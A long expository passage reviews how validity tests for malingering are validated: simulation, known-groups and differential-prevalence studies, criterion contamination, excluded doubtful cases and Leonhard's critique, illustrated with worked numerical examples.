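This is weaker evidence against the tests than it first appears because, as Fox and Vincent acknowledge, the study had no control group of people answering honestly for themselves. Every student was playing someone with PTSD, including those whose character had nothing to gain. Nearly 62 per cent of the students whose character's lawsuit was over scored above 14 on the SIMS, compared with 17 per cent of the Spanish patients who really had symptoms after an accident. Acting may itself have raised SIMS scores in all four groups. Without an honest group, the data cannot show whether the tests would have separated feigners from honest people.

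Reading that a lawyer wants you to seem impaired is a weak substitute for wanting the money. Fox and Vincent did not pay participants because they wanted to isolate the effect of the suggestion, and participants' feedback indicated that some may not have taken every task seriously or remembered their story. The small differences could therefore mean that hints have little effect on claimants, or only that they have little effect on students who will not get the award. Only a study with real awards could show which explanation is right.

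About a third of the students (137) had been physically or psychologically hurt in a car accident that was not their fault. Scores on the four tests were related to one another in similar ways in this group and in the whole sample. This is some evidence that having been through such an accident does not completely change how people feign. It does not show whether their scores were as high, and the study did not establish whether any of them had ever had PTSD.

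### Whether a shared strategy is enough

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply to much of this that validity tests detect how people respond, whatever their motives. The TOMM detects people who get easy items wrong, and the SIMS detects people who claim too many odd symptoms. If a student feigning for course credit and a claimant seeking a million dollars make the same mistakes, the test will catch both. For simulation results to apply to real malingerers, both groups have to use similar strategies to look ill.

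The most direct test of this defence compares simulators with real examinees suspected of malingering. *Are We Honestly Studying Malingering?* (Brennan and Gouvier, 2006) made this comparison. It began as Brennan's (2004) master's thesis at Louisiana State University, which concluded that the overall results supported the use of simulation designs. The thesis also found it unnecessary to match simulators to suspected malingerers on age and race. If so, the youth of student simulators is a smaller problem than it seems. It is still a problem when the genuine patients are much older, because age can affect honest scores too. In the SIMS coaching experiment, for example, the patients averaged 41 and the simulators about 21.

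Clegg reached a similar result with people applying for disability benefits. He gave 64 of them the SIMS and a depression questionnaire with a scale for feigning, and used the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS) to classify them as honest or suspected malingerers. He then randomly assigned 63 people from the community to answer the same two questionnaires honestly or to feign depression. The suspected malingerers and the simulators both scored higher than both honest groups and did not differ significantly from each other.

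That is what the defence predicts, but it doesn't prove that the two groups are the same. About half of Clegg's 63 volunteers were simulators, and a study with roughly 30 people in each group has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. A smaller difference could easily go unnoticed and still change how many people cross a cutoff.

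Choosing suspects with the SIRS is a more serious weakness because it risks criterion contamination. The SIRS and the SIMS both test for symptoms that genuine patients seldom report, so Clegg's suspects were likely to resemble simulators on the SIMS. Any careful feigners who passed the SIRS would have been counted in his honest group.

Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 real malingerers, 60 claim too many odd symptoms, as student simulators do, and 40 make only modest, believable claims. A test flags 54 of the first group (90 per cent) and 4 of the second (10 per cent). If researchers pick their suspects with a similar test, about 93 per cent of the suspects (54 out of 58) will be people who fake like students. The researchers will report that simulators and suspects behave alike and that the test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, when its real sensitivity is 58 per cent.

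Evidence also suggests that feigners use different strategies. In Fox and Vincent's study, scores on the three tests based on reported symptoms correlated fairly closely with one another (0.51 to 0.65) but much more weakly with scores on the TOMM, a memory test (0.12 to 0.28 in absolute value). Many students exaggerated their distress without doing badly on the TOMM. Fox and Vincent take this as support for the view that malingering has several components, and recommend giving both kinds of test. So results from simulators carry over only to claimants who fake in the same area. For example, a student told to fake memory loss will fail the TOMM more often than a claimant who complains only of nightmares.

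The defence of simulation studies is stronger for general differences than for exact cutoffs. A Palo Alto University summary describes an attempt to replicate results for two newer SIMS scales in a new sample. The scales separated feigned from honest responses overall, but the suggested cutoff, a score above 6, missed too many feigners, and a lower cutoff did somewhat better. If a cutoff can fail in a second simulation study, researchers can't assume it will work unchanged on real claimants. Rogers's example supports the same caution, since the personality-questionnaire formula did much worse on known groups than on simulators.

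### What only confirmed malingerers can show

Experiments can answer more of the original objection than critics sometimes allow. Researchers can vary warnings, symptom information, coaching and small penalties, and so far warnings, coaching on the tests and penalties have made volunteers feign more carefully. Researchers could also give volunteers weeks to prepare, or ask people with a genuine injury to exaggerate it, to see whether real symptoms help people feign. Existing experiments can already correct some overoptimistic figures. For instance, a developer who tests the SIMS only on unwarned students would expect the higher cutoff to catch 78 per cent of feigners, but a simple warning can reduce that to 59 per cent.

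No ethics committee would let researchers threaten students with prison or offer them a life-changing sum to lie convincingly, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to be the kind who choose to lie. Experiments therefore cannot establish how people feign when the stakes are that high and the decision is their own, or what proportion of real malingerers use each strategy. In the invented example above, the test's true sensitivity depended on the split between 60 clumsy feigners and 40 careful ones, and testing more student volunteers could not have revealed that split.

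To learn whether the strategies seen in the laboratory also occur in real cases, researchers need people whose malingering is certain from evidence other than a similar test, such as a confession or a video of someone doing what they claim they cannot do. Even then, the proportion of malingerers using each strategy would be uncertain, because those who confess or are caught on camera may be more careless than the rest.

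## Known-groups designs: people already classified by other evidence

Confessions and incriminating videos are too rare to provide enough cases for a study, so researchers testing an indicator on real claimants and defendants rely on weaker evidence, usually results from a psychological examination these people have already had. The evidence used to sort people into feigners and genuine cases is called the criterion. Many researchers speak of criterion groups rather than known groups because nobody knows for certain who was feigning.

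Known-groups designs avoid many of the objections to simulation because the examinees have real money or liberty at stake. But researchers don't have a correct label for every person, as they do when they tell participants whether to feign.

### How researchers sort real examinees

Researchers often identify feigned mental illness with a structured interview, in which the examiner asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. Common choices are the SIRS, which Clegg used with his disability applicants, and its second edition, the SIRS-2. The SIRS itself misclassifies some people, and estimates of how many vary between studies.

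The strictest criterion for feigned memory loss is a score below chance on a test with two choices per item. The usual cutoff was 18 or fewer right out of 50, a result that someone guessing would get less than 5 per cent of the time. Leonhard, a psychologist and persistent critic of the field, argues that examiners now use a much looser threshold of 20 per cent. On a 50-item test, anyone with 21 or fewer right would meet that threshold, and a person who guessed throughout would score that low about one time in six.

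Most examinees who fail a performance validity test do not score below chance, so researchers more often count failures. Two failed PVTs put a person in the feigning group. The reason for asking for two is easiest to see with numbers. Take 1,000 litigants, of whom 400 are feigning, and give each of them three PVTs with a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, which Leonhard treats as typical. If the tests make their errors independently, the results look like this:

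| Tests failed | Feigning | Honest | Share feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 437 | 10% |
| One | 150 | 146 | 51% |
| Two or three | 200 | 17 | 92% |

People who fail two tests are very probably feigning, and people who fail none are very probably honest. Those who fail only one are about equally likely to be either, so many researchers leave them out.

Formal criteria combine test scores with other evidence. Slick, Sherman and Iverson published the most widely adopted set for malingered cognitive problems in 1999, distinguishing possible, probable and definite malingering. An examinee met the test-based part of the criteria by scoring significantly below chance on one forced-choice test or by failing two or more validity tests. In their 2020 revision, they extended the criteria to feigned bodily and psychiatric complaints and set four conditions. The person must have an external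 incentive and must present in a way that indicates feigning or exaggeration. The test results or complaints must differ markedly from other evidence, and no developmental, medical or psychiatric condition may fully explain the behaviour. Each validity test should have a false-positive rate of 10 per cent or less, and the examinee should fail at least two of every seven. They dropped a requirement from a 2012 version that the combined probability that the person was performing below their real ability be at least 95 per cent. They appear to assume only that a positive finding under their rules is more likely to be right than wrong.

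In practice, many examiners decide whether someone is malingering from validity tests alone. Leonhard cites a survey in which 47.8 per cent of forensic neuropsychologists did so.

### One questionnaire and two criteria

Rogers, Gillard and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of the MMPI-2-RF Validity Scales for Feigned Mental Disorders*, used two criteria in a large sample of people examined for civil cases. The MMPI-2-RF is a restructured form of the MMPI-2 questionnaire, with modified validity scales. The researchers used the SIRS-2 to identify people feigning a mental disorder, and below-chance scores on the TOMM and another forced-choice test, the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, to identify people feigning cognitive impairment.

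Two of the questionnaire's scales, F-r and FP-r, separated people feigning mental disorders from genuine patients by more than two standard deviations (d > 2.00), which corresponds to an AUC above 0.92 if scores are normally distributed. F-r counts answers that are rare in the general population, and FP-r counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. An F-r score below 80 ruled out most feigned mental disorders, and a cutoff of 90 or more on FP-r gave a false-positive rate of only 0.01. Genuine patients averaged below 55 on FP-r whatever their diagnosis, close to the general-population average of 50. This is much better than the older F scale, on which genuine patients with post-traumatic stress disorder averaged 87.

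Most of the same scales were of little use for assessing feigned cognitive impairment. Two others, FBS-r and RBS, showed some promise for ruling it out, but only alongside other clinical data.

So the same questionnaire, in the same sample, looked excellent or poor depending on how the researchers picked out the feigners. Rogers and his co-workers had predicted this, since most of the scales look for improbable psychiatric complaints, and someone faking memory loss has no need to make any. The weak link between memory-test failures and symptom reports among Fox and Vincent's students fits this explanation. But part of the gap arises because the SIRS-2 and the FP-r scale use similar questions, which makes the questionnaire look better when the SIRS-2 picks out the feigners. Both catch people who claim symptoms that real patients rarely have, while the two-choice memory tests use a different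 method. The group comparisons alone can't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

### When the criterion is wrong

Even a criterion that has nothing in common with the new test will distort the results if it puts people in the wrong groups. Suppose 600 of 2,000 people examined, or 30 per cent, are feigning. The criterion has a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, close to the figures for the rule of two failures out of three above. The new test has a true sensitivity of 70 per cent and a true specificity of 90 per cent, and its errors are independent of the criterion's.

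| Criterion's label | Really feigning | Really honest | Total | Flagged by the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigning | 300 | 70 | 370 | 210 + 7 = 217 |
| Genuine | 300 | 1,330 | 1,630 | 210 + 133 = 343 |

The researchers see only the last two columns, so they would report a sensitivity of 217 / 370, or 59 per cent, and a specificity of 1,287 / 1,630, or 79 per cent. Since the field expects a specificity of 90 per cent, they might well abandon the test, although its true specificity meets that standard. Even a perfect test would appear to have a sensitivity of only 81 per cent, because it would flag the 300 real feigners in the first row but not the 70 honest people there. Its specificity would appear to be 82 per cent.

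The size of the error also depends on the setting. If the researchers ran the same study in an ordinary clinic where only 10 per cent of patients feign, nearly half the people in the feigning group would be honest, so most of the error would shift to that group's results. The reported figures would become 42 and 87 per cent, although neither the test nor the criterion had changed. A reader comparing the two studies might conclude that the test works differently on clinic patients.

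Researchers could in principle calculate the true figures from the reported ones if they knew the base rate of malingering and the criterion's error rates. But estimates of those rates come from earlier studies whose criteria were also fallible. Some statisticians have tried to avoid this problem with models that don't use a criterion.

The criterion can flag honest people as well as miss feigners. Leonhard cites a study in which between 45 and 75 per cent of patients with various brain injuries failed PVTs while distracted. In a commentary, Faust (2023), a psychologist who has served as an expert witness for both plaintiffs and defendants, describes another source of false positives. Some examiners treat a score of 5 or less on a digit-repeating test as a sign of poor effort, on a scale where the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. A person with an IQ of 80 would be expected to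 score about 6 without any injury, so an honest examinee could be flagged for scoring just one point lower, a third of a standard deviation.

Some evidence suggests that requiring several failures does not simply pick out the most badly injured people. Neuropsychologists at a San Francisco clinic examined 150 consecutive people with injury claims, 115 of whom had traumatic brain injuries. None of the 26 with moderate or severe brain injuries failed two of the clinic's three PVTs, but some of those with mild ones did. If real damage caused multiple failures, they should have been more common among the badly injured. Under looser definitions that counted a single failure, the rates were about equal, and if anything slightly higher among the badly injured. This would be expected if real impairment causes some isolated failures, though 26 people are too few to settle the question.

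### When the criterion and the new test overlap

The figures of 59 and 79 per cent in the worked example are based on the assumption that the new test and the criterion make their mistakes independently. If the two work in the same way, they will tend to misclassify the same people. This is criterion contamination, the same problem that made Clegg's comparison of the SIRS and the SIMS doubtful.

With the same 2,000 people and the same criterion, the new test might instead catch 270 of the 300 feigners whom the criterion caught, but only 150 of the 300 whom the criterion missed. Among honest people, the new test might flag 42 of the 70 whom the criterion wrongly flagged and 98 of the other 1,330. It would be exactly as accurate as before, catching 420 of 600 feigners (70 per cent) and wrongly flagging 140 of 1,400 honest people (10 per cent). But the researchers would now report a sensitivity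 of 312 / 370, or 84 per cent, and a specificity of 1,382 / 1,630, or 85 per cent.

The general formula for the reported sensitivity is:

[b(S₁S₂ + c) + (1 − b)(F₁F₂ + k)] / [bS₁ + (1 − b)F₁]

Here b is the base rate, S₁ and S₂ are the true sensitivities of the criterion and the new test, and F₁ and F₂ are their false-positive rates. Among feigners, c is how much more often both tests flag the same person than they would if their errors were independent, and k is the same quantity among honest people. With independent errors both are zero. In the second version of the example, c is 0.10 and k is 0.025. At the largest values these accuracies allow, 0.15 and 0.045, the reported sensitivity reaches 100 per cent, even though the new test misses three feigners in ten.

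Errors in the criterion lower the reported sensitivity, and overlap between the criterion and the test raises it. At some intermediate level of overlap the two effects would cancel and the reported sensitivity would be correct, but researchers could not tell this from their table of agreements and disagreements.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between tests. Faust describes researchers who form their groups with the TOMM and a closely related test, then judge a new measure by how well it agrees with those groups. The more the new measure resembles the TOMM, the better it will look. A measure that caught careful feigners whom the TOMM misses would look worse, because each one it caught would count as a false positive. Examiners who choose the tests with the best published figures may therefore end up with a set of tests that all fail in the same way.

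Researchers can reduce the problem by classifying people with a different kind of evidence. The MMPI-2-RF study did this with its below-chance criterion, which depends on picking wrong pictures or numbers rather than on claiming symptoms. But people who feign clumsily on one kind of test may also do so on another, so a different method may not remove the overlap entirely.

### The excluded middle

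Many researchers would have left Mr. Smith out of a known-groups study because they require at least two failed tests for the feigning group and none for the genuine group. He failed the Word Memory Test but got every forced-choice item right on the other word-list test. In the example with three tests, 296 of the 1,000 litigants failed exactly one and would be left out for the same reason. Faust notes that real studies can exclude close to half of their participants, or more.

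There is a good reason to exclude doubtful cases: about half of these people are feigning, so putting them all in either group would mislabel about half of them. If all feigners were equally easy to catch and all honest people equally likely to pass, excluding the doubtful cases would simply make the labels more accurate and bring the reported figures closer to the truth.

But people differ. Suppose 400 litigants include two kinds of feigner and two kinds of honest examinee, and a new test does much better with one kind than the other:

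| Examinees | Number | Flagged by the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant feigners | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Careful feigners | 80 | 36 (45%) |
| Honest, mildly impaired | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| Honest, severely impaired | 60 | 15 (25%) |

Across all 400 people, the test has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. If the careful feigners and the severely impaired patients have mixed results on the criterion and the researchers drop them, the sample shrinks by 35 per cent and the reported sensitivity and specificity both rise to 95 per cent. By those figures, a flag multiplies the odds of feigning by 19. Among the people who were dropped, it multiplies the odds by only 0.45 / 0.25, or 1.8. Examiners need the test mostly for doubtful cases, and for those the published figure is about ten times too high. Real data would not divide so neatly, but the error would be in the same direction.

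Faust adds that this fault can change how tests rank against each other. If researchers studying one test exclude half their sample and researchers studying another exclude a tenth, the first test may look better only because the people left in its sample were easier to classify.

Researchers can partly test how much this matters in real data by analysing the same people with and without the doubtful cases. *Collinearity, tetrachoric correlation, and criterion group assignment of examinees* (2025) describes such an analysis of 313 people examined for civil cases. Counting those with one failure as valid performers, instead of excluding them, made very little difference to the tests' accuracy. This is reassuring about the choice many researchers make about these cases, but less so about accuracy itself, because PVT failures still defined the groups. A careful feigner who passed every test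 counted as a valid performer in both versions of the analysis, and so did one with a single failure when the doubtful cases were included.

The same researchers found that scores on ordinary ability tests fell steadily as the number of failed PVTs rose, with people who failed one scoring between those who failed none and those who failed two. This could mean that feigning comes in degrees, that the one-failure group mixes honest people and feigners, or that people with worse genuine impairments fail more validity tests. In each case, people with one failure differ from those at both ends, and a study that excludes them covers only part of the population that examiners see.

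### Strict criteria and clumsy feigners

A stricter criterion makes researchers surer of their labels but identifies very few feigners. At the San Francisco clinic, neuropsychologists defined definite malingering as failing all three PVTs or scoring below chance on at least one, and 3 of the 150 litigants (2 per cent) met that definition. Trueblood and Schmidt, who counted only below-chance scores, found malingering in 7.5 per cent of 106 patients. Using a more lenient criterion, other researchers classed 48 per cent of a group of litigants as having questionable motivation.

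An often-quoted estimate of malingering in legal cases is 40 per cent, give or take 10, while a rival review estimated 15 per cent, give or take 15. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Faust objects to applying any single figure to everyone. He expects much less malingering among parents in custody disputes than among people resubmitting a rejected disability claim. He also notes that estimates based on clear cases may not apply to unclear ones, and that the accuracy of estimates that include unclear cases depends on how well those cases were guessed.

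If even 15 per cent of the San Francisco litigants were feigning, that would be 22 or 23 people, but only three met the strict definition. At that rate, researchers running a known-groups study would have to examine about 2,000 litigants to find 40 definite malingerers. The group would also be unrepresentative of feigners, because to meet the definition a person must fail everything or avoid correct answers too consistently for chance to explain. Someone who had read about validity tests, or had thought about how a person with a mild concussion would perform, would be unlikely to do either.

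Sensitivity measured on a strictly defined group shows how well a test catches people whose feigning was already evident, so it is probably an upper limit for feigners in general. A looser criterion brings in more typical feigners but also more honest people, and the worked example with 2,000 examinees showed how those honest people affect the figures. Strictness affects specificity less, provided that researchers are careful about whom they classify as genuine. If they put everyone who falls short of the strict definition in the genuine group, that group will include many feigners, and the new test will seem to misclassify many honest people.

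### Leonhard's critique and the replies

Leonhard's two-part review in *Neuropsychology Review* (2023) combined several of these complaints with some of his own. He rated about 60 studies of the TOMM, from roughly its first two decades, using QUADAS-2, a checklist medical researchers use to assess the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. He found all of them at high risk. He argued that researchers often present agreement between two validity tests as evidence that the tests detect malingering, when it is evidence only that they measure something similar. He also argued that accuracy falls well below the published claims after accounting for the excluded cases.

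He also complained that none of the more than 100 validation studies he examined gave confidence intervals. With a typical sample of 44 people, a specificity of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the true specificity could easily be below the 90 per cent that the 2020 criteria require.

He also criticized positive likelihood chaining, a common way of combining several tests. The examiner starts with the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for every failed test, but ignores the tests the person passed. Suppose an examinee fails two of ten PVTs, each with a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, at a base rate of 40 per cent. The starting odds are 0.67, and each failure multiplies them by 5, giving odds of 16.7, or a 94 per cent probability of malingering. But each pass should also multiply the odds, by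 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.556. Eight passes bring the odds down to 0.15, or a probability of 13 per cent.

The second calculation is also wrong, because it assumes that the tests err independently and that a person who feigns does so on every kind of test. Someone feigning only a poor memory would pass tests of other abilities, so those passes should count for less. Still, ignoring all eight passes cannot be correct. In his reply to the published commentaries, Leonhard reports that one commentator, Jewsbury, agreed and noted that the method guarantees a finding of malingering for anyone who fails at least four tests, however many others they pass. Leonhard compares it to a ratchet, which can tighten a screw but never loosen it. Faust has seen the results in court, where experts claimed near-certainty after two or three failures among five to ten tests.

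Leonhard's most damaging claim about known-groups studies was that validity tests are so alike that a second failure adds almost nothing to the first. Across 25 pairings of tests from published studies, he found an average correlation of 0.92 between pass-or-fail results. He compared a second failure to a second bathroom scale, which can confirm a man's weight but does not shorten his life expectancy any further. If he is right, the rule requiring two failures is barely stricter than a rule requiring one.

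The argument is flawed because two tests that both detect feigning will agree to some extent in a group that contains feigners and honest people, even if their errors are independent. Suppose two such tests each have a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and 40 per cent of the group are feigning. By the approximation that Leonhard used, their results correlate at about 0.35. With a sensitivity of 69 per cent, the correlation is about 0.55. Yet even with the weaker pair, a second failure raises the probability of feigning from 77 to 94 per cent. A second test would be redundant if it agreed with the first among feigners alone and among honest people alone, and Leonhard's reply shows that he and Jewsbury disagreed on this point.

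*Collinearity, tetrachoric correlation, and criterion group assignment of examinees* reports that the calculation behind the 0.92 correlation contained errors, and that the corrected average was 0.57. A correlation of 0.92 would still be too high to explain if the tests' errors were independent, but 0.57 is close to what tests of average accuracy would produce under that condition. The comparison is rough because the accuracy of the tests and the base rate in those cases are uncertain. The paper also reports that using several PVTs classified people better than using one. On this point, Leonhard's critics have the better case.

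Leonhard's argument is stronger on contamination and excluded cases. Faust thought Leonhard might be overstating his case somewhat, though less than many colleagues would assume, and accepted most of his main concerns. Faust also thought that science can start from imperfect criteria, as many fields have. Leonhard said that the figures in the reviews, including his own, deserve great caution because they come from such flawed studies, and that the true base rate of malingering and the true accuracy of any detection method are unknown.

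Another commentator, Bush, discussed the legal consequences. American federal judges apply the Daubert standard to decide whether expert testimony is scientific enough for a jury to hear. Leonhard and Leonhard (2024), in the law review article *Neuropsychological Malingering Determination*, called malingering determinations an illusion of scientific lie detection, and Leonhard holds that courts should not admit them. Supporters of the tests objected in *SVTs and PVTs are Not Junk Science* that the critics treated validity tests as if they were polygraphs and overlooked the breadth and depth of the research. Breadth is a partial answer at best, because studies that sort people in the same way will share the mistakes of that method.

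Faust also raised a problem that a better criterion would not solve. A person with a real brain injury who exaggerates it belongs in both the feigning group and the genuine group of a known-groups study. Faust asked about 20 lawyers, most of them for the defence, whether the most common head-injury claimant was injured or uninjured, and exaggerating or not. Almost all chose injured and exaggerating. The poll was informal, but Faust considers it virtually certain that such cases occur, and gives reasons why lawsuits might produce them, such as long delays in payment and a fear that an honest account will not be believed.

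## Differential-prevalence designs: groups with different incentives to feign

Some claimants are injured and also exaggerating, which makes them hard to classify as either genuine or feigning. A differential-prevalence design avoids this problem by comparing whole groups, such as patients who are suing over an injury and patients who are not. If feigning is more common among those who are suing, a good indicator should flag a larger share of them.

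### What a gap between two groups can mean

An indicator flags the feigners it catches and the honest people it gets wrong. The share of a group that it flags is therefore:

P = b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp)

Here P is the share flagged, b is the base rate of feigning, Se is the indicator's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. An indicator with a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent would flag 22 per cent of litigants if 30 per cent of them were feigning (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10). It would flag 12 per cent of the other patients if 5 per cent of them were feigning (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.10).

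The researchers see only the 22 and the 12 per cent, and very different situations produce the same two figures:

| Situation | Feigning among litigants | Feigning among others | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, large difference in feigning | 30% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 22% and 12% |
| Strong test, small difference in feigning | 15% | 2.5% | 90% | 90% | 22% and 12% |
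| Nobody feigning, honest litigants fail more often | 0% | 0% | Any | 78% for litigants, 88% for others | 22% and 12% |

The first two rows give the same result for a simple reason. If the indicator is equally accurate in both groups, subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives:

P₁ − P₂ = (b₁ − b₂) × (Se + Sp − 1)

The 10-point gap is 0.25 × 0.4 in the first row and 0.125 × 0.8 in the second. Any other pair with the same product would fit equally well, so the comparison cannot yield the test's sensitivity or specificity, however many people take part. To estimate those, researchers need more tests or more groups, and some further assumptions. In the third row, the gap is unrelated to feigning.

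The comparison does set lower limits on the test's sensitivity and specificity. If the indicator works equally well in both groups and flags feigners at least as often as honest people, the share flagged in each group lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. Sensitivity must therefore be at least 22 per cent and specificity at least 88 per cent. The sensitivity limit is too low to be of much use, but the specificity limit is close to the 90 per cent the field requires.

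Researchers also need large samples, because most people in both groups are honest, which makes the difference between the groups smaller. If a test flags 22 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other, they need about 220 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they could compare known feigners with known honest people, the same test would flag 50 per cent of the feigners and 10 per cent of the honest people, and about 20 people in each group would be enough.

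### Claimants who sue and claimants who do not

Lanyon and Almer (2002), in *Characteristics of Compensable Disability Patients Who Choose to Litigate*, compared two groups of people who all had disability claims. Almer, a psychiatrist, had examined all 142 of them between 1994 and 1997. The researchers counted 96 as litigating because they had hired a lawyer or clearly meant to, and 46 as not litigating. Everyone had taken the MMPI-2. The table gives the scales that matter most here:

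| Scale | Litigating | Not litigating |
|---|---|---|
| Hypochondriasis (Hs) | 76.5 | 65.7 |
| Depression (D) | 74.6 | 64.9 |
| Hysteria (Hy) | 80.4 | 66.6 |
| L (claims of unusual virtue) | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| F (rare symptoms) | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| K (defensiveness) | 51.6 | 49.1 |

The litigants scored significantly higher on the first three scales, which measure symptoms and distress. Calculated from the published test statistics, the gaps on Hs and Hy were about 0.75 and 0.85 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly on L, F or K, the scales meant to detect distorted answers.

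Lanyon and Almer concluded that conscious or unconscious distortion did not explain the litigants' higher symptom scores. This conclusion assumes that F would have detected any distortion, which is what a validation study has to test. A claimant who exaggerates back pain and low mood has no reason to report the rare psychiatric problems that many F items describe. Lanyon and Almer would have found the same result if litigants had exaggerated more often but F could not detect it.

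The result would also look the same if F worked and the two groups feigned equally often. Everyone in the study had an incentive to feign, since the people without lawyers also had claims. Lanyon and Almer deliberately kept compensation available to everyone so that they could study the choice to sue. They point out that earlier researchers had often treated the availability of compensation and involvement in a lawsuit as the same thing, and had compared litigants with patients who had no legal business. But their design makes the contrast in incentives weak for testing an indicator. With groups of 96 and 46, the study could also have missed a true difference on F of about a third of a standard deviation.

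The litigants' higher symptom scores may have explanations other than exaggeration. For example, people with worse injuries may be more likely to sue. To check this, research assistants rated the physical damage in each case on a four-point scale, and the differences shrank only slightly when Lanyon and Almer adjusted for the ratings. The differences on Hs and Hy also appeared among claimants whose injuries were purely psychological. But two people with the same physical damage can be in different amounts of pain, and the one in more pain may be more likely to sue.

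Lanyon and Almer favoured another explanation, that people who sue differ in personality from those who don't. In their practice, litigants had seemed more dramatic and more eager to be heard in court. They acknowledged that a proper test would need psychological data from before the injury, which they did not have.

### Litigation and validity scales across many studies

Other researchers have compared litigants with patients who were not suing, which is a stronger contrast. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) combined 73 studies of the MMPI-2, 18 of which relied entirely on a differential-prevalence design. Rogers and colleagues excluded these 18 when calculating how well each scale detects feigning, because such a design cannot show which people were feigning. They used the 18 studies only for other comparisons, including the effect of litigation.

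Litigating patients scored an average of 0.44 standard deviations higher than other patients on the F scale, and the average difference across the validity scales was 0.43. Simulators differed from genuine patients on the F scale by 2.21 standard deviations, five times as much. Rogers and colleagues concluded that a lawsuit alone has only modest effects, and that their data cast doubt on the assumption that litigation greatly increases feigning and on the use of differential-prevalence designs in feigning research.

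The small effect is weaker evidence against the assumption than the researchers suggest. Even if litigation increased feigning a great deal, most litigants could still be honest, and their scores would pull the group average down. Suppose that real feigners score 2.21 standard deviations above honest patients on F, as simulators do, and that 30 per cent of litigants and 5 per cent of other patients are feigning. The difference between the two groups would then be about 0.43, almost exactly what the researchers found. If real feigners are more careful than simulators, the difference in feigning rates would have to be larger to produce the same result. A difference of 0.43 could also arise if litigants feign no more than anyone else and the stress of a lawsuit raises their scores a little.

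Results also varied widely around the average. Three of the studies compared litigating and non-litigating patients with head injuries, and found differences on F of 0.90, 0.14 and 0.11. If litigation had a fixed effect on feigning, studies of such similar patients should agree more closely, although their samples were small (60 to 112 people). The studies may have differed in how much money was at stake, how lawyers had prepared the litigants or which cases the examiners happened to see.

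What people are suing for also matters. In the same meta-analysis, parents in custody disputes averaged 45.7 on F, below the general population's 50, and about 59 on K, the scale for defensiveness. Other people examined for legal purposes averaged 66.5 on F. Parents who want custody have reason to look healthy, so grouping all litigants together would mix people who want to seem ill with people who want to seem well. But comparing custody cases with injury claims can be informative, because both groups are under the stress of a legal dispute. The custody parents' low scores suggest that this stress does not raise F on its own, or at least not enough to outweigh the wish to look healthy. The groups still differ greatly, though, because the injury claimants have injuries and most of the parents do not.

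### The effect of money after a head injury

The best-known evidence that incentives matter comes from *Money matters*, a 1996 meta-analysis in which Binder and Rohling compared head-injury patients who had a financial incentive with those who did not. They combined 17 reports on 18 groups, with 2,353 people, and looked at disability, symptoms and objective findings. The patients with incentives showed more abnormality and disability, with an average effect size of 0.47, even though their injuries were less severe on the whole. The difference was particularly large after mild head injuries.

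If the effect size is read as Cohen's d, a randomly chosen patient with an incentive would do worse than a randomly chosen patient without one about 63 per cent of the time. That difference is meaningful across thousands of claims, but it is little help in judging any one claimant.

The study supports the assumption behind differential-prevalence designs, that groups with more to gain contain more people who exaggerate. It does not validate any indicator, because the researchers measured how ill people appeared, not whether a validity test flagged them. It also does not prove that the extra disability was feigned. Patients may recover more slowly because a legal case makes them attend to every symptom, or because they fear that getting better will cost them a settlement they think they deserve. Either can happen without lying, so an indicator that flagged such patients as feigning would be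 wrong.

### Injury, stress and referral

Patients with incentives had less severe injuries, which seems to rule out the objection that litigants do badly because they are more badly hurt. It also points to a problem with how people enter these studies. In one study Lanyon and Almer cite, all 30 patients with mild head injuries were in litigation, compared with 18 of the 30 with moderate or severe injuries. Most people with a mild concussion and no lawsuit probably recover and never see a neuropsychologist. Those who do see one may go because their symptoms are unusually persistent. If so, honest people in the comparison group would be sicker than typical concussion patients, and the effect of incentives would look smaller than it is. If researchers recruited the comparison group from an emergency department instead, most of its members would have recovered, and the effect would look larger.

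The psychologist Lees-Haley proposed that lawsuits can themselves cause a "litigation response syndrome", a stress reaction whose symptoms resemble the complaints people list as damages. An honest litigant with this reaction would report more symptoms than an honest patient outside court. This is more likely to affect symptom validity tests, which depend on what people report, than performance validity tests, because worry about a court case seems less likely to make someone fail to recognise pictures they saw a few minutes earlier. A differential-prevalence study of a picture-memory test is therefore somewhat less open to this objection than a study of a questionnaire.

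Lawyers also influence who gets examined. Donders, for instance, examined Mr. Smith for the opposing lawyer. At the Kentucky forensic practice, the odds of malingering were about half as high among people sent by their own lawyer as among people sent by the opposing side (odds ratio 0.48). Defence lawyers may ask for an examination mainly when a claim already looks doubtful. Claimants may also try harder to prove their injuries to an examiner they regard as hostile. Either way, a researcher who took litigants from a practice that works mostly for insurers would find a larger gap than one who used a practice that works mostly for claimants, even if both used the same test.

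### Incentives in ordinary clinics

Some differential-prevalence evidence comes from outside the courts. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of 6,484 patients whom clinicians had tested for ordinary medical reasons. It included only five well-researched performance validity tests, among them the TOMM and the Word Memory Test, and left out patients with dementia or intellectual disability because the tests wrongly flag too many of them. In the four studies that excluded people who might gain something from being ill, 10 per cent of patients failed, compared with 16 per cent in 42 others.

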